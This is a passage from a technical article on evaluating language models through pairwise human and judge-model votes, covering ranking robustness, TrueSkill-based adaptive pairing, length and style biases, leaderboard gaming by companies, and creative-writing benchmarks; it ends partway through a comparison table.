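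| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, judge model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were both losses by one version of GPT-4 to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved that version from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Such upsets have an unusually large effect, but if the model had about 5,000 votes, deleting the two losses would raise its rating by only about 0.3 points. The two versions must therefore have had almost equal ratings, and neither was the clear leader.

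The percentages make large datasets look more fragile than they are. In a direct contest with N votes, a lead is clear at the 95% level if the winner has about 1.96√N more wins than losses, and deleting that many wins removes the lead. That is 20 deletions with 100 votes, or 20% of the data, but 1,960 deletions with a million votes, or 0.2%. Deleting a small percentage of votes can therefore remove even a clear lead, but two votes out of 57,477 is far fewer than that would take.

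Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more stable because it used expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. That may have helped, but MT-bench also had only six models, and its top two may have been further apart in score. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings change more easily when scores are close.

Their results are more worrying for rankings that already use intervals. In some cases, a model was alone in first place according to its bootstrap interval but lost that status after a few votes were deleted. Any fixed cut-off will have some models just above it, so an evaluator who declares a single winner should check how many deletions would reverse the result. The influential votes are also worth reading. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, classified the two Chatbot Arena votes as atypical, but an atypical preference can be sincere, and deleting votes because they are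 inconvenient would bias the ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, another critique of Arena, objected that the same model could receive noticeably different scores when a company submitted it twice. Arena replied that the scores agreed within a reasonable confidence interval, and that the critique had left the intervals out. The reply is reasonable, but if two copies of one model can differ by several points, a lead of that size over a rival is no evidence that the leader writes better.

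## Which pairs should raters see, and how many?

Votes are most useful on pairs of models whose order is still in doubt. An evaluator can find these pairs by using the results so far to choose each new comparison, which is called *adaptive pairing*. With many models, this can reduce the number of votes needed by more than half. It can also make the results look more reliable than they are, so some pairs should always be chosen at random.

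### Why lopsided pairs teach little

If model A beats a much weaker model D 99% of the time, almost every vote on that pair confirms what the evaluator already knew. The information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one model beats the other, so one vote on an even pair gives about as much information as three votes on models 400 points apart, or 25 votes on models 800 points apart.

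TrueSkill has a measure of how close a contest should be, called *match quality*:

quality = √(2β² / c²) × exp(−(μ_A − μ_B)² / (2c²))

As in the update equations, c² = 2β² + σ_A² + σ_B². The exponential shrinks as the gap between the μs grows, and the square root shrinks as the σs grow. The quality can be at most 1, when the two models' skills are equal and perfectly known. With the standard β and a σ of 1 for each model, the quality is 0.97 if the μs are equal and 0.41 if they are 8 points apart.

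Two new models have a TrueSkill match quality of only 0.45, because their skills are so uncertain that they may be far apart. This low score makes sense in a game, where players want a fair match, but an evaluator needs to compare new models because votes on them provide the most information.

### Ranking translation systems with fewer votes

The best-known test of adaptive pairing with TrueSkill comes from machine translation. In the field's annual contest, judges ranked five systems' translations of a sentence, which gave ten pairwise comparisons per ranking. The number of comparisons needed grew with the square of the number of systems, so the organisers often had to hire less reliable crowd workers to collect enough of them.

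In *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014) adapted TrueSkill to this task, using votes on ten language pairs from the 2013 contest. They set τ to 0 because the systems didn't change during the contest. They also made β grow with the number of comparisons, so that the order of the votes would matter less. With 6,400 comparisons and their starting σ of 0.5, β is 40, so each vote moves the ratings very little.

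With such a large β, though, match quality is close to 1 for every pair and can't guide the choice. They replaced it with exp(−|μ_A − μ_B|), which is 0.90 for systems 0.1 apart and 0.37 for systems 1 apart. The selection rule has four steps:

1. Pick a system, for instance the one with the largest σ.
2. Use the new formula to give every possible opponent a weight, and scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
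3. Draw an opponent at random with those probabilities.
4. Draw a sentence at random and show a judge both translations.

In the French–English contest, which had 13 systems, the first fifth of the comparisons covered all the pairs fairly evenly, while most of the last fifth were between systems ranked close together.

Sakaguchi and colleagues compared TrueSkill with two other methods. Expected Wins, the contest's official score, averaged a system's win rates against its opponents and ignored ties. Mark Hopkins and Jonathan May's method, like TrueSkill, represented each system's quality as a bell curve, but it fitted all the votes together. Each method learned from 400 to 6,400 comparisons and then predicted whether each of 2,000 other judgments, all by researchers, was a win, a loss or a tie. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

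| Comparisons | Expected Wins | Hopkins and May | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Votes from researchers and crowd workers* | | | |
| 400 | 46.5 | 47.1 | 47.9 |
| 800 | 47.1 | 47.5 | 48.3 |
| 1,600 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 49.3 |
| 3,200 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 49.3 |
| 6,400 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| *Votes from researchers only* | | | |
| 400 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| 800 | 47.5 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| 1,600 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 49.3 |
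| 3,200 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 49.7 |
| 6,400 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 49.7 |

These percentages are low partly because judges often disagreed. Even a method that always predicted the most common result for each pair of systems would have scored only 52.5%.

With the mixed votes, TrueSkill did better with 1,600 comparisons than either rival did with 6,400. With researchers' votes alone, it needed about half as many comparisons as they did, and by 6,400 comparisons it was barely ahead. When both used only researchers' votes, Hopkins and May's model did better than TrueSkill on perplexity, which tests the predicted probabilities and not just the most likely result.

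Some of the savings may come from the rating system rather than the choice of pairs. TrueSkill chose its own comparisons while the other methods used random ones, so the test changed both the rating system and the pairing. The test also drew TrueSkill's comparisons from votes that judges had already cast. The same limits apply to the larger saving claimed for the French–English contest, where TrueSkill sorted the systems into groups with 25,000 comparisons instead of the official 80,000.

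In a side experiment, training on 400 five-way rankings of stories gave 49.2% accuracy, about the same as training on 1,600 separate pairs. Each ranking was therefore about as useful as four pairwise votes, although it implies ten comparisons. Ranking still saves reading, since a judge reads five texts instead of the eight in four separate pairs.

### Random pairs in the E2E challenge

Dušek and colleagues also used TrueSkill in the E2E challenge, which compared 21 systems that wrote restaurant descriptions. Crowd workers produced 2,979 five-way rankings for quality, or 29,790 pairwise comparisons. Collecting these and the separate rankings for naturalness took 235 hours and cost $314.

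The organisers credit TrueSkill with cutting the number of comparisons by more than half, because workers judged an average of only 9.5 of the 21 systems on each of the 630 test inputs. But the software picked the five outputs at random, so the saving came from not judging every system on every input, which any rating method that links results across inputs would allow. The organisers had no complete set of comparisons to check the ranking against.

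One system was clearly best for quality, but the votes couldn't separate the next 13 from one another. Random pairing used many comparisons on the two weakest systems, which were far behind the rest. Adaptive pairing could have shifted some of those comparisons to the middle group, where they would have been more useful.

Prolific used adaptive pairing in a live study, *HUMAINE*. The study's 27 models formed 351 pairs, but each of the 22 demographic groups supplied only about 970 judgments, or fewer than three per pair. Prolific therefore used a method derived from TrueSkill to concentrate each group's votes on models with similar skills, then calculated the published scores with a separate Bradley–Terry model. Using separate methods is sensible because a method can choose pairs well even if its ratings depend on the order of the votes.

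### Looking only for the best model

Someone who only wants to find the best model can use even fewer votes by not ranking the others. *Dueling bandit* algorithms do this by tracking which models could still be the best and no longer collecting votes on the rest.

In *Active Evaluation*, Mohankumar and Khapra (2022) tested 13 of these algorithms on 13 datasets, including translations, summaries and paraphrases. They counted the comparisons each algorithm needed to identify the best system in at least 190 of 200 runs. RMED, the most efficient, needed on average 80% fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs equally often.

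| Dataset | Systems | All pairs equally | RMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–English translation | 14 | 2,837 | 1,707 |
| Summaries | 11 | 5,893 | 1,162 |
| E2E challenge | 16 | 65,739 | 3,753 |
| Paraphrases | 28 | 825,211 | 24,132 |

The E2E dataset contained only 17,089 votes, so these runs must have drawn the same votes repeatedly, and the results are simulated estimates of what a live study might need. RMED's advantage over equal pairing should still grow with the number of systems. In the paraphrase data, the votes needed grew with the square of the number of systems under equal pairing, but only in proportion to it under RMED.

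The method assumes that one system beats all the others, but no such system exists if raters' preferences go in a circle. Mohankumar and Khapra cut the number of human votes by a further 89% by using automatic metrics instead when the metrics' predictions had high confidence. They had to leave out the summaries, on which every metric did worse than random guessing, and they advise checking a metric against some human votes before relying on it.

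### Choosing prompts instead of pairs

An evaluator can also save votes by showing raters the prompts most likely to produce a clear preference. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares the probabilities that two models gave to the words of their own outputs, and puts the prompts with the largest differences first.

This method reduced ties most when the two models were similar. For two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, the top fifth of the prompts produced about 54% fewer ties than a random selection. For two sizes of another model, Dolly, the reduction was 22%. In comparisons between Flan-T5 and Dolly, one version of the measure reduced ties by 10% and the other slightly increased them. All the models were small by current standards, with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The method also requires probabilities that aren't available for many commercial models.

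For stories, a large difference between two outputs is a poor sign that raters will prefer one, because two stories can differ in every sentence and still be equally good. Choosing prompts by how much the outputs differ also changes the mix of prompts, which can change which model wins. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend using the method to decide which prompts to judge first, not which to discard.

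### Choosing the most informative vote

A Bayesian method can choose pairs by how much the next vote should teach:

expected gain = H(average win probability) − average H(win probability)

Here H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is 1 bit for a 50–50 result and 0 for a certain one. The averages cover the plausible values of the two skills. The formula subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if the evaluator knew both skills exactly. With TrueSkill's standard settings, a vote on two new models should provide about 0.54 bits, and a vote on two equal models with σ = 1 about 0.025. Match quality ranks these two pairs in the opposite order.

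Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, reanalysed an image compression study that had chosen its pairs by information gain. Their own Bayesian method, BBQ, reduces the number of votes needed by estimating how often each rater guesses, not by choosing pairs. On unscreened raters' votes about images, BBQ identified the same best item from a random resample as from the full data 62% of the time, compared with 24% for a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model that ignores rater quality. On *HUMAINE* votes, the two methods were almost equal, at 97.5% and 97.3%. Modelling rater quality is most useful when many raters are careless.

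Aczel and colleagues also warn that bootstrap results need caution when a study has chosen its pairs adaptively. Education researchers had already learned why.

### What went wrong with school essays

In *comparative judgement*, examiners compare students' essays in pairs instead of marking them, and a Bradley–Terry model gives each essay a score. The usual reliability figure estimates how much of the variation in the scores is real:

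reliability = (variance of scores − average squared standard error) / variance of scores

Adaptive pairing can make ratings look more reliable than they are. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that it could produce reliability values above 0.8 from random data. This effect may have inflated early results, such as the reliability of 0.97 that *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported for 564 geography essays.

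Adaptive pairing can make scores spread out too far, and the extra spread looks like real variation. Suppose four essays are equally good and every vote is a coin toss. A Swiss tournament pairs essays that have the same number of wins, so the two first-round winners meet in the second round, and so do the two losers. One essay always finishes with two wins and one with none, and no vote contradicts that order. If each winner had instead met the loser of the other pair, all four essays would have tied with one win each a quarter of the time. Adaptive pairing leaves out these comparisons, which could have shown that the early wins were luck.

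Adaptive pairing also inflated reliability with real essays. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, compared adaptive and random pairing on essays from English GCSEs, exams taken in England at 16. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, the study used 150 essays of about 500 words, with a separate set of examiners for each version. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97, but when examiners compared every possible pair within a subset of the essays, reliability was only 0.82 (later revised to 0.84). Random pairing gave 0.70 (later 0.72), yet its scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks. Adaptive pairing may still have been more efficient, but 0.97 greatly overstated how well it had worked.

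The bias can be partly corrected. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, simulated 100 essays with 20 comparisons each and tested four ways of keeping the scores finite. All four greatly reduced the bias with random pairs, but only one did so with Swiss pairing. That method adds a tiny fraction of a win in each direction between every pair of essays, including those far apart. Adding fictitious comparisons with an average essay, much like Newman's remedy for models that never win, was not enough with Swiss pairing. A bootstrap correction removed most of the bias whichever method they started with.

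Luck in the early votes affects a ranking of models less than a ranking of essays, because each model usually gets hundreds of votes, while an essay gets perhaps 20. Uneven pairing can still put models in the wrong order if no single set of ratings fits their win rates. Random pairs provide a check on both problems. Another check is to report how well scores from two independent groups of judges agree, as recommended in *Reliability*, a guide from the comparative judgement company No More Marking.

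### How many comparisons does each text need?

No More Marking asks schools for 20 comparisons per essay. Each comparison involves two essays, so a set of 100 needs 1,000 comparisons. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per text are generally enough. They also recommend aiming for a reliability of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. Across 49 assessments, reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per text, while reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37.

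These numbers are for scoring individual texts. If six models each wrote 600 stories, ten comparisons per story would take 18,000 votes. Ranking the models takes far fewer votes, because the evaluator needs only a reliable average for each model.

### A plan for six models

Suppose an evaluator can collect 2,000 comparisons of 500-word stories by six models, which form 15 pairs. At five minutes per comparison, that is about 170 hours of reading. The evaluator recruits 100 raters, who each make ten comparisons in each of two rounds.

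The evaluator gathers 600 prompts in the mix of genres the ranking should represent, and every model writes one story for each. Generating stories costs little compared with paying people to read them, so it is better to add prompts than to collect several stories from each model for the same prompt or several votes on the same pair of stories.

Round one uses 300 prompts. For each prompt, the evaluator divides the six stories into three pairs and gives each pair to one rater. Five such divisions cover all 15 pairs of models, so rotating through them gives every pair of models 60 votes, for a total of 900. The other 100 votes are second readings of pairs that another rater has already judged, to measure disagreement.

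If the models are fairly close and the votes are independent, each gap now has a margin of error of about 51 points. The order of any pair with a smaller gap is still uncertain.

In round two, 600 votes go to pairs in doubt and 300 are spread evenly across all pairs. To measure consistency, the last 100 votes go to repeats, in which each rater sees one of their round-one pairs again in the opposite order. The ratings exclude the second readings and the repeats, which leaves 1,800 votes. Two-thirds of these are on pairs chosen without looking at the results.

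The benefit depends on how many pairs share the 600 targeted votes:

| Use of round two's 900 votes | Margin on the gap between the top two |
|---|---|
| All spread evenly | ±36 points |
| 300 spread evenly, 600 shared by three separate close pairs | ±32 points |
| 300 spread evenly, 600 on the top two | ±23 points |

With only six models, sharing the targeted votes among three pairs barely helps. Putting them all on the top two gives an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of about 34 points, whereas even pairing needs a lead of 51 points for the same chance. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand whether first place matters more than the rest of the order. Raters will have compared the top two on only about 80 of the 600 prompts, so most of the extra votes can go to new pairs of stories.

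In both rounds, each model's story appears first in half of its comparisons. Raters can choose either story or "no preference", and the evaluator fits the ratings both with and without these ties.

The evaluator then fits Bradley–Terry to all 1,800 votes and again to only the 1,200 evenly spread ones. If two models change places between the two fits, their order isn't reliable. Finally, the evaluator randomly divides the raters into two groups of 50 and fits each group's votes separately. If the groups rank different models first, the evaluator should report a tie for first place.

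## What besides quality sways the votes?

Length has the strongest consistent effect of the features that researchers have measured in large sets of votes. Formatting and tone matter less, and there is less evidence on position and first impressions. A company can also raise its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best. Because each vote covers a single pair, voters can miss that a model writes much the same story every time, a fault that regular users soon notice.

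### Longer answers win more often

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a chat service whose users sometimes compare two answers side by side. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (A token is a word or part of a word, and 2,000 tokens are roughly 1,500 English words.)

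Better models may write longer answers, in which case these figures overstate the effect of length alone. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated the effect of length on Chatbot Arena votes while controlling for which models wrote the answers. The table shows the advantage from a typical difference (one standard deviation) in each feature.

| Feature | Coefficient | Advantage in Elo points |
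|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 |

If two models were equally good, the longer answer would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length.

Tone has a small effect too. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of Arena answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but much of this advantage disappeared once the fit controlled for length and for which models wrote the answers. In that fit, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and 0.238 for length. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot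 to insult them.

### Position, waiting and first impressions

Arena corrects some of its votes for a bias toward the left-hand side but doesn't report the size of that bias. Randomizing which side each story appears on removes most of its effect. Suppose the left-hand story wins 55% of the time when two stories are equally good, and A would beat B 60% of the time without this bias. A then wins 64.7% of comparisons when it is on the left and 55.1% when it is on the right, which averages 59.9%. If A were always on the left, its lead would grow from 70 points to 105.

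Users of Scale AI's service tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, perhaps because they assumed the model was thinking harder. Adjusting for loading time alone moved a version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before it answers from second place to seventh. A writing evaluation that uses saved stories avoids this bias by showing both stories at once.

Reading time is harder to control. Two 3,000-word stories take about 25 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and a rater in a hurry may judge them by their openings. Suppose raters who stop after the first page choose A 70% of the time, while those who finish choose A 45% of the time. If 40% of raters stop early, A wins 55% of the votes, even though raters who finish prefer B.

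In experiments on answers to questions, *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Readers notice short answers and bad grammar immediately, but they have to check facts. The same could happen with long stories, where the equivalent of a factual error might be an ending that contradicts the second chapter. Having crowd workers score accuracy separately from other qualities didn't significantly improve their judgments, so a longer rating form may not help. The people running an evaluation can record how long each rater spends on a pair and ask a question about each story's ending.

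Length and a striking opening are the most worrying influences on votes for long fiction. Formatting is less of a concern because headers and lists rarely belong in a story, and the evaluator can remove them before anyone votes.

### How style control works

*Style control* adds features such as length to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the fit can separate their effect from the models' ratings. With one feature, the log-odds that A beats B become:

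θ_A − θ_B + γ × z

Here z measures how much longer A's output is than B's, and γ is the effect of length. The program estimates γ from the votes along with the θs.

In the running example, A beat B in 60 of 100 comparisons. Suppose A usually wrote the longer story. For simplicity, let z be +1 when A's story is longer and −1 when B's is.

| Longer story | Comparisons | A's wins | A's win rate | Log-odds |
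|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 80 | 52 | 65% | 0.619 |
| B's | 20 | 8 | 40% | −0.405 |

The fit must satisfy θ_A − θ_B + γ = 0.619 and θ_A − θ_B − γ = −0.405. Solving these equations gives θ_A − θ_B = 0.107 and γ = 0.512. A's lead falls from 70 points to 19, and the fit predicts that A would win only 53% of comparisons between stories of equal length.

The new lead is also less certain. Its margin of error is about 87 points, up from about 70, because A's story was the shorter one in only 20 comparisons. If A's story had always been longer, the votes between A and B alone could not have separated the effect of A's skill from the effect of story length.

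To control for length, LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, rather than using a simple +1 or −1. An extra 20 tokens therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Controlling for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from sixth to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth.

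The idea came partly from work on judge models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated which of two answers a judge model would have preferred had they been the same length. This raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

### Is style part of the quality?

Style control adjusts ratings for features such as length and formatting. This makes sense for factual answers, because padding a correct answer with headings doesn't make it more correct. Style and substance are much harder to separate in fiction. A reader may love a story for its sentences, and a longer story may have better characters because it has room to develop them. Style control could therefore penalise a model for writing well.

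The objection is sound. In the example above, the 80 and 20 comparisons would look the same whether raters liked length for its own sake or A's longer stories were better. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. To separate the two explanations, an editor could pad some stories with sentences that add nothing, and different raters could compare the original and padded versions with the same rival story. If the padded versions won more often than the originals, raters would be rewarding length itself.

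The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry as the default for its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected search votes differently. An adjustment estimated from coding questions and general chat may also be wrong for stories.

For fiction, it is best to deal with length before the vote, by giving every model the same word limit and checking that the stories stay within it. The evaluator can also publish a length-controlled rating as a check, but should not adjust for tone, vocabulary or rhythm. Matching a bleak tone to a bleak story takes skill, and adjusting for tone would remove some of the credit for it.

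### Testing many versions and publishing the best

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found that some companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and choose which to release. Meta tested 27 versions on the main Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

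The luck that inflates a leader's score also inflates the best of several versions, even if all are equally good. If each score has a standard error of s, the best of N scores is too high by an average of:

d_N × s

where d_N is the average highest value in N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

| Equally good versions tested | Inflation with a margin of ±20 | Inflation with a margin of ±10 |
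|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 16 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 23 points | 11 points |

Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in their simulations, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and 50 points for 20 versions in another. By the formula, the scores would need standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points to produce these gains. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That estimate fits the last row of the table, since 3,000 votes give a margin of roughly 10 points.

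But LMArena's figure covers only luck, and versions of a model can also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measured score has a margin of ±10, picking the highest-scoring of ten versions gains 32 points on average, of which 30 come from real differences in quality. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, and it is, but a rival allowed only one entry could still rank lower with a stronger set of models because it couldn't choose among them this way.

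Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live site. Two identical copies of one model differed by only 17 points, but two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them.

The version of a model that does best on the Arena may not be the one the public gets. In an April 2025 statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". That entry's rank fell when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone.

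### Who gets the data, and which models stay

Companies whose models appear more often also collect more of the public's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for a model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

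This data can help a company train a model specifically for the Arena. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of difficult Arena prompts. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%, while its score on the MMLU exam fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replies that a judge model decided these comparisons, so they don't measure the gain in human votes. This objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that the model learned something specific to Arena prompts from the Arena data.

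The site had also stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. The difference is modest, but removing models can distort ratings when the mix of prompts changes. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths depended on the task. When they removed one halfway through, as the tasks shifted, its rank changed and so did the order of the other three.

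### Arena's reply and what has changed

Arena first responded that it publishes only the score of the version a company releases. Willison thought this did not address the paper's main point. The problem remains, because a company can choose which version to release after seeing the scores.

In its longer reply, LMArena disputes several facts. It says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit several versions, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also puts the share of open models at 40.9%, against the 8.8% it attributes to the paper. But the 8.8% leaves out open-weight models such as Llama, and the paper's own estimates for all open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

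Since September 2025, Arena has labelled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until the model collects enough votes after its release. The new votes reduce the effect of luck in the original score. If a company chose a version after 1,000 votes, about a third of that effect remains when the model reaches 3,000 votes in total, and a tenth when it reaches 10,000. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and removes a model released early on the site if the public version differs.

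Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score, including those of withdrawn versions, and limiting each company to a small number of private tests, such as three at a time. The 2026 policy still allows several private versions and sets no fixed limit. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests with the companies.

### False votes

People who want a particular model to win can also cast false votes. Researchers have found that organised voting can move models up or down a public leaderboard, because voters can sometimes tell which model wrote an answer even when its name is hidden. The model may reveal its name or have a recognisable style. Scale AI acknowledges that its leaderboard could be manipulated.

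The main defences against manipulation are to verify voters, limit each person's influence and look for suspicious patterns. Scale AI allows one account per verified user, and people with fewer than 20 comparisons cast 95.3% of its votes. Arena filters out anomalous voters and discards votes when an answer reveals a model's identity. No filter catches everything, but a writing study that recruits its own raters and assigns their pairs at random is much harder to manipulate.

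### When the ranked companies are also customers

Arena has sold detailed performance analyses to AI companies and other businesses since September 2025. Annualised revenue from this service rose from $30 million in December to $100 million by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so the income may not recur. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

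TechCrunch's podcast interview with two of Arena's founders, *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, raised the question of whether Arena has a conflict of interest because it takes money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Sacra's investor research piece *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* argues that the same labs pay for private tests and compete on the public leaderboard, which creates a conflict of perception even if the scoring is sound.

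Arena argues that its business depends on trust. Customers would have little reason to pay for its evaluations if people thought the public ranking was for sale. Its ranking software is also open, although it releases only part of the votes. These are good reasons to doubt that Arena would sell a higher score. The greater risk is in decisions that outsiders can't fully check, such as how many private tests to allow and how often to show each model. Arena earns more when labs run more tests, so it has a reason not to limit them.

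### The same story every time

Raters can overlook a model's lack of variety even when they vote honestly and the stories are well matched. Suppose model E answers every request for a ghost story with the same tale of a lighthouse keeper, while model F writes a different story each time. If E's tale is better than 60% of F's stories, E wins 60% of the comparisons and leads by 70 points. Each rater sees the tale only once, so they have no reason to mark it down for repetition.

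Someone who uses the models regularly may well prefer F. Suppose a writer who judges quality consistently asks each model for five drafts and keeps the best. E's story beats all five of F's drafts only 0.6⁵ = 8% of the time, so F supplies the better story 92% of the time.

The essayist Gwern, in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, calls this narrowing of a model's outputs "mode collapse" and blames benchmarks that score each text in isolation. The essay is about models from 2024 and contains no measurements, so it isn't evidence of how repetitive current models are. It proposes practical tests, including one in which a model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story and expands it again, and is scored on the number of rounds before the story repeats. In another, the evaluator adds a random word or object to each prompt and uses software to measure how much the stories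 differ in meaning.

These tests of variety also need a check on quality, because random nonsense would score well on variety alone. Human raters can judge variety and quality together if the evaluator shows them five stories by each of two models for the same prompt and asks which set they would rather read. Each vote then requires reading ten stories instead of two, so an evaluator could run this as a small separate study and publish the result beside the main ranking.

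## Can a language model replace the human raters?

Judge models often rank language models in much the same order as people do, even when they disagree with people about many individual pairs. Replacing human raters with a judge model is riskier for fiction, because the judge's mistakes can favour one style of prose, and a model that writes in that style may rank far higher than human readers would rank it. An evaluator who uses a judge model therefore still needs some human votes to measure how much its ratings differ from people's.

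### Why leaderboards use judge models

The main reason to replace human raters with a language model is cost. LMSYS (2024) listed three benchmarks that use judge models and cost $10 to $25 for each model tested. It described the cost of human votes on Chatbot Arena only as "very high". The plan for six models involves 170 hours of reading, which would cost roughly $2,000 at the $12 an hour that Fein and colleagues paid crowd workers. Professional writers charge more.

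Judge models are also fast. In an example run from EQ-Bench, a family of tests by the developer Samuel Paech, scoring a model and comparing it with one other took three minutes.

Anyone can also repeat the evaluation by sending the same stories to the same judge with the same instructions. But *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* warns that earlier results become impossible to reproduce once a company retires or changes the judge.

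### Three leaderboards

Surge AI, which sells human evaluation to AI developers, uses human judges for its leaderboard, *Hemingway-bench*. Professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors made more than 5,000 comparisons without knowing which model wrote each output. Some prompts ask for fiction, but others ask for business documents or an email to a landlord.

EQ-Bench's creative writing test uses a single judge model. Two secondary accounts that quote the test's documentation, the Japanese guide *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* and *Exploring the Art of AI*, identify the judge as Claude Sonnet 4. Surge AI describes it as based on Claude 3.7, which may have been true of an earlier version. The prompts target things that language models do badly, such as humour, romance and tracking where characters are in a room. The judge first scores each story alone to give the model a rough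 rank, then compares that model's stories with those of models ranked nearby.

The creative writing test uses Glicko, not TrueSkill, to calculate its ratings. Its sister test, EQ-Bench 3, which measures emotional intelligence, uses TrueSkill according to its code documentation, but in May 2025 EQ-Bench's website described EQ-Bench 3's scores as Bradley–Terry ratings.

Lech Mazur's benchmark uses several language models as judges. In the original version, which Epoch AI describes, seven judges graded each story from 0 to 10 by answering 16 questions. The judges now compare stories in pairs, and the benchmark corrects for those that favour the first story. Its bootstrap resamples the judges as well as the stories, so a rating that depends heavily on one judge gets a wider interval.

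The leading models on EQ-Bench come from *best llms for writing*, a software vendor's page that wrongly describes the judges as trained raters.

| | Hemingway-bench | EQ-Bench creative writing | Mazur's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Creative, business and everyday writing | 32 fiction prompts, each used three times | Short stories with ten required elements |
| Judges | Professional writers | One Claude model | Several judge models |
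| Ratings | Elo scale | Glicko, weighted by margin | Thurstone-style, based on margins |
| Leaders | Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro (August 2026) | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (April 2026) | GPT-5.4 at two settings, Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) |

### Where the orders disagree

The lists of leaders differ partly because Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were not in the April rankings. A fairer comparison uses only the eight models that both Hemingway-bench and Mazur's benchmark rated:

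| Model | Rank by professional writers | Rank by judge models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 3 |
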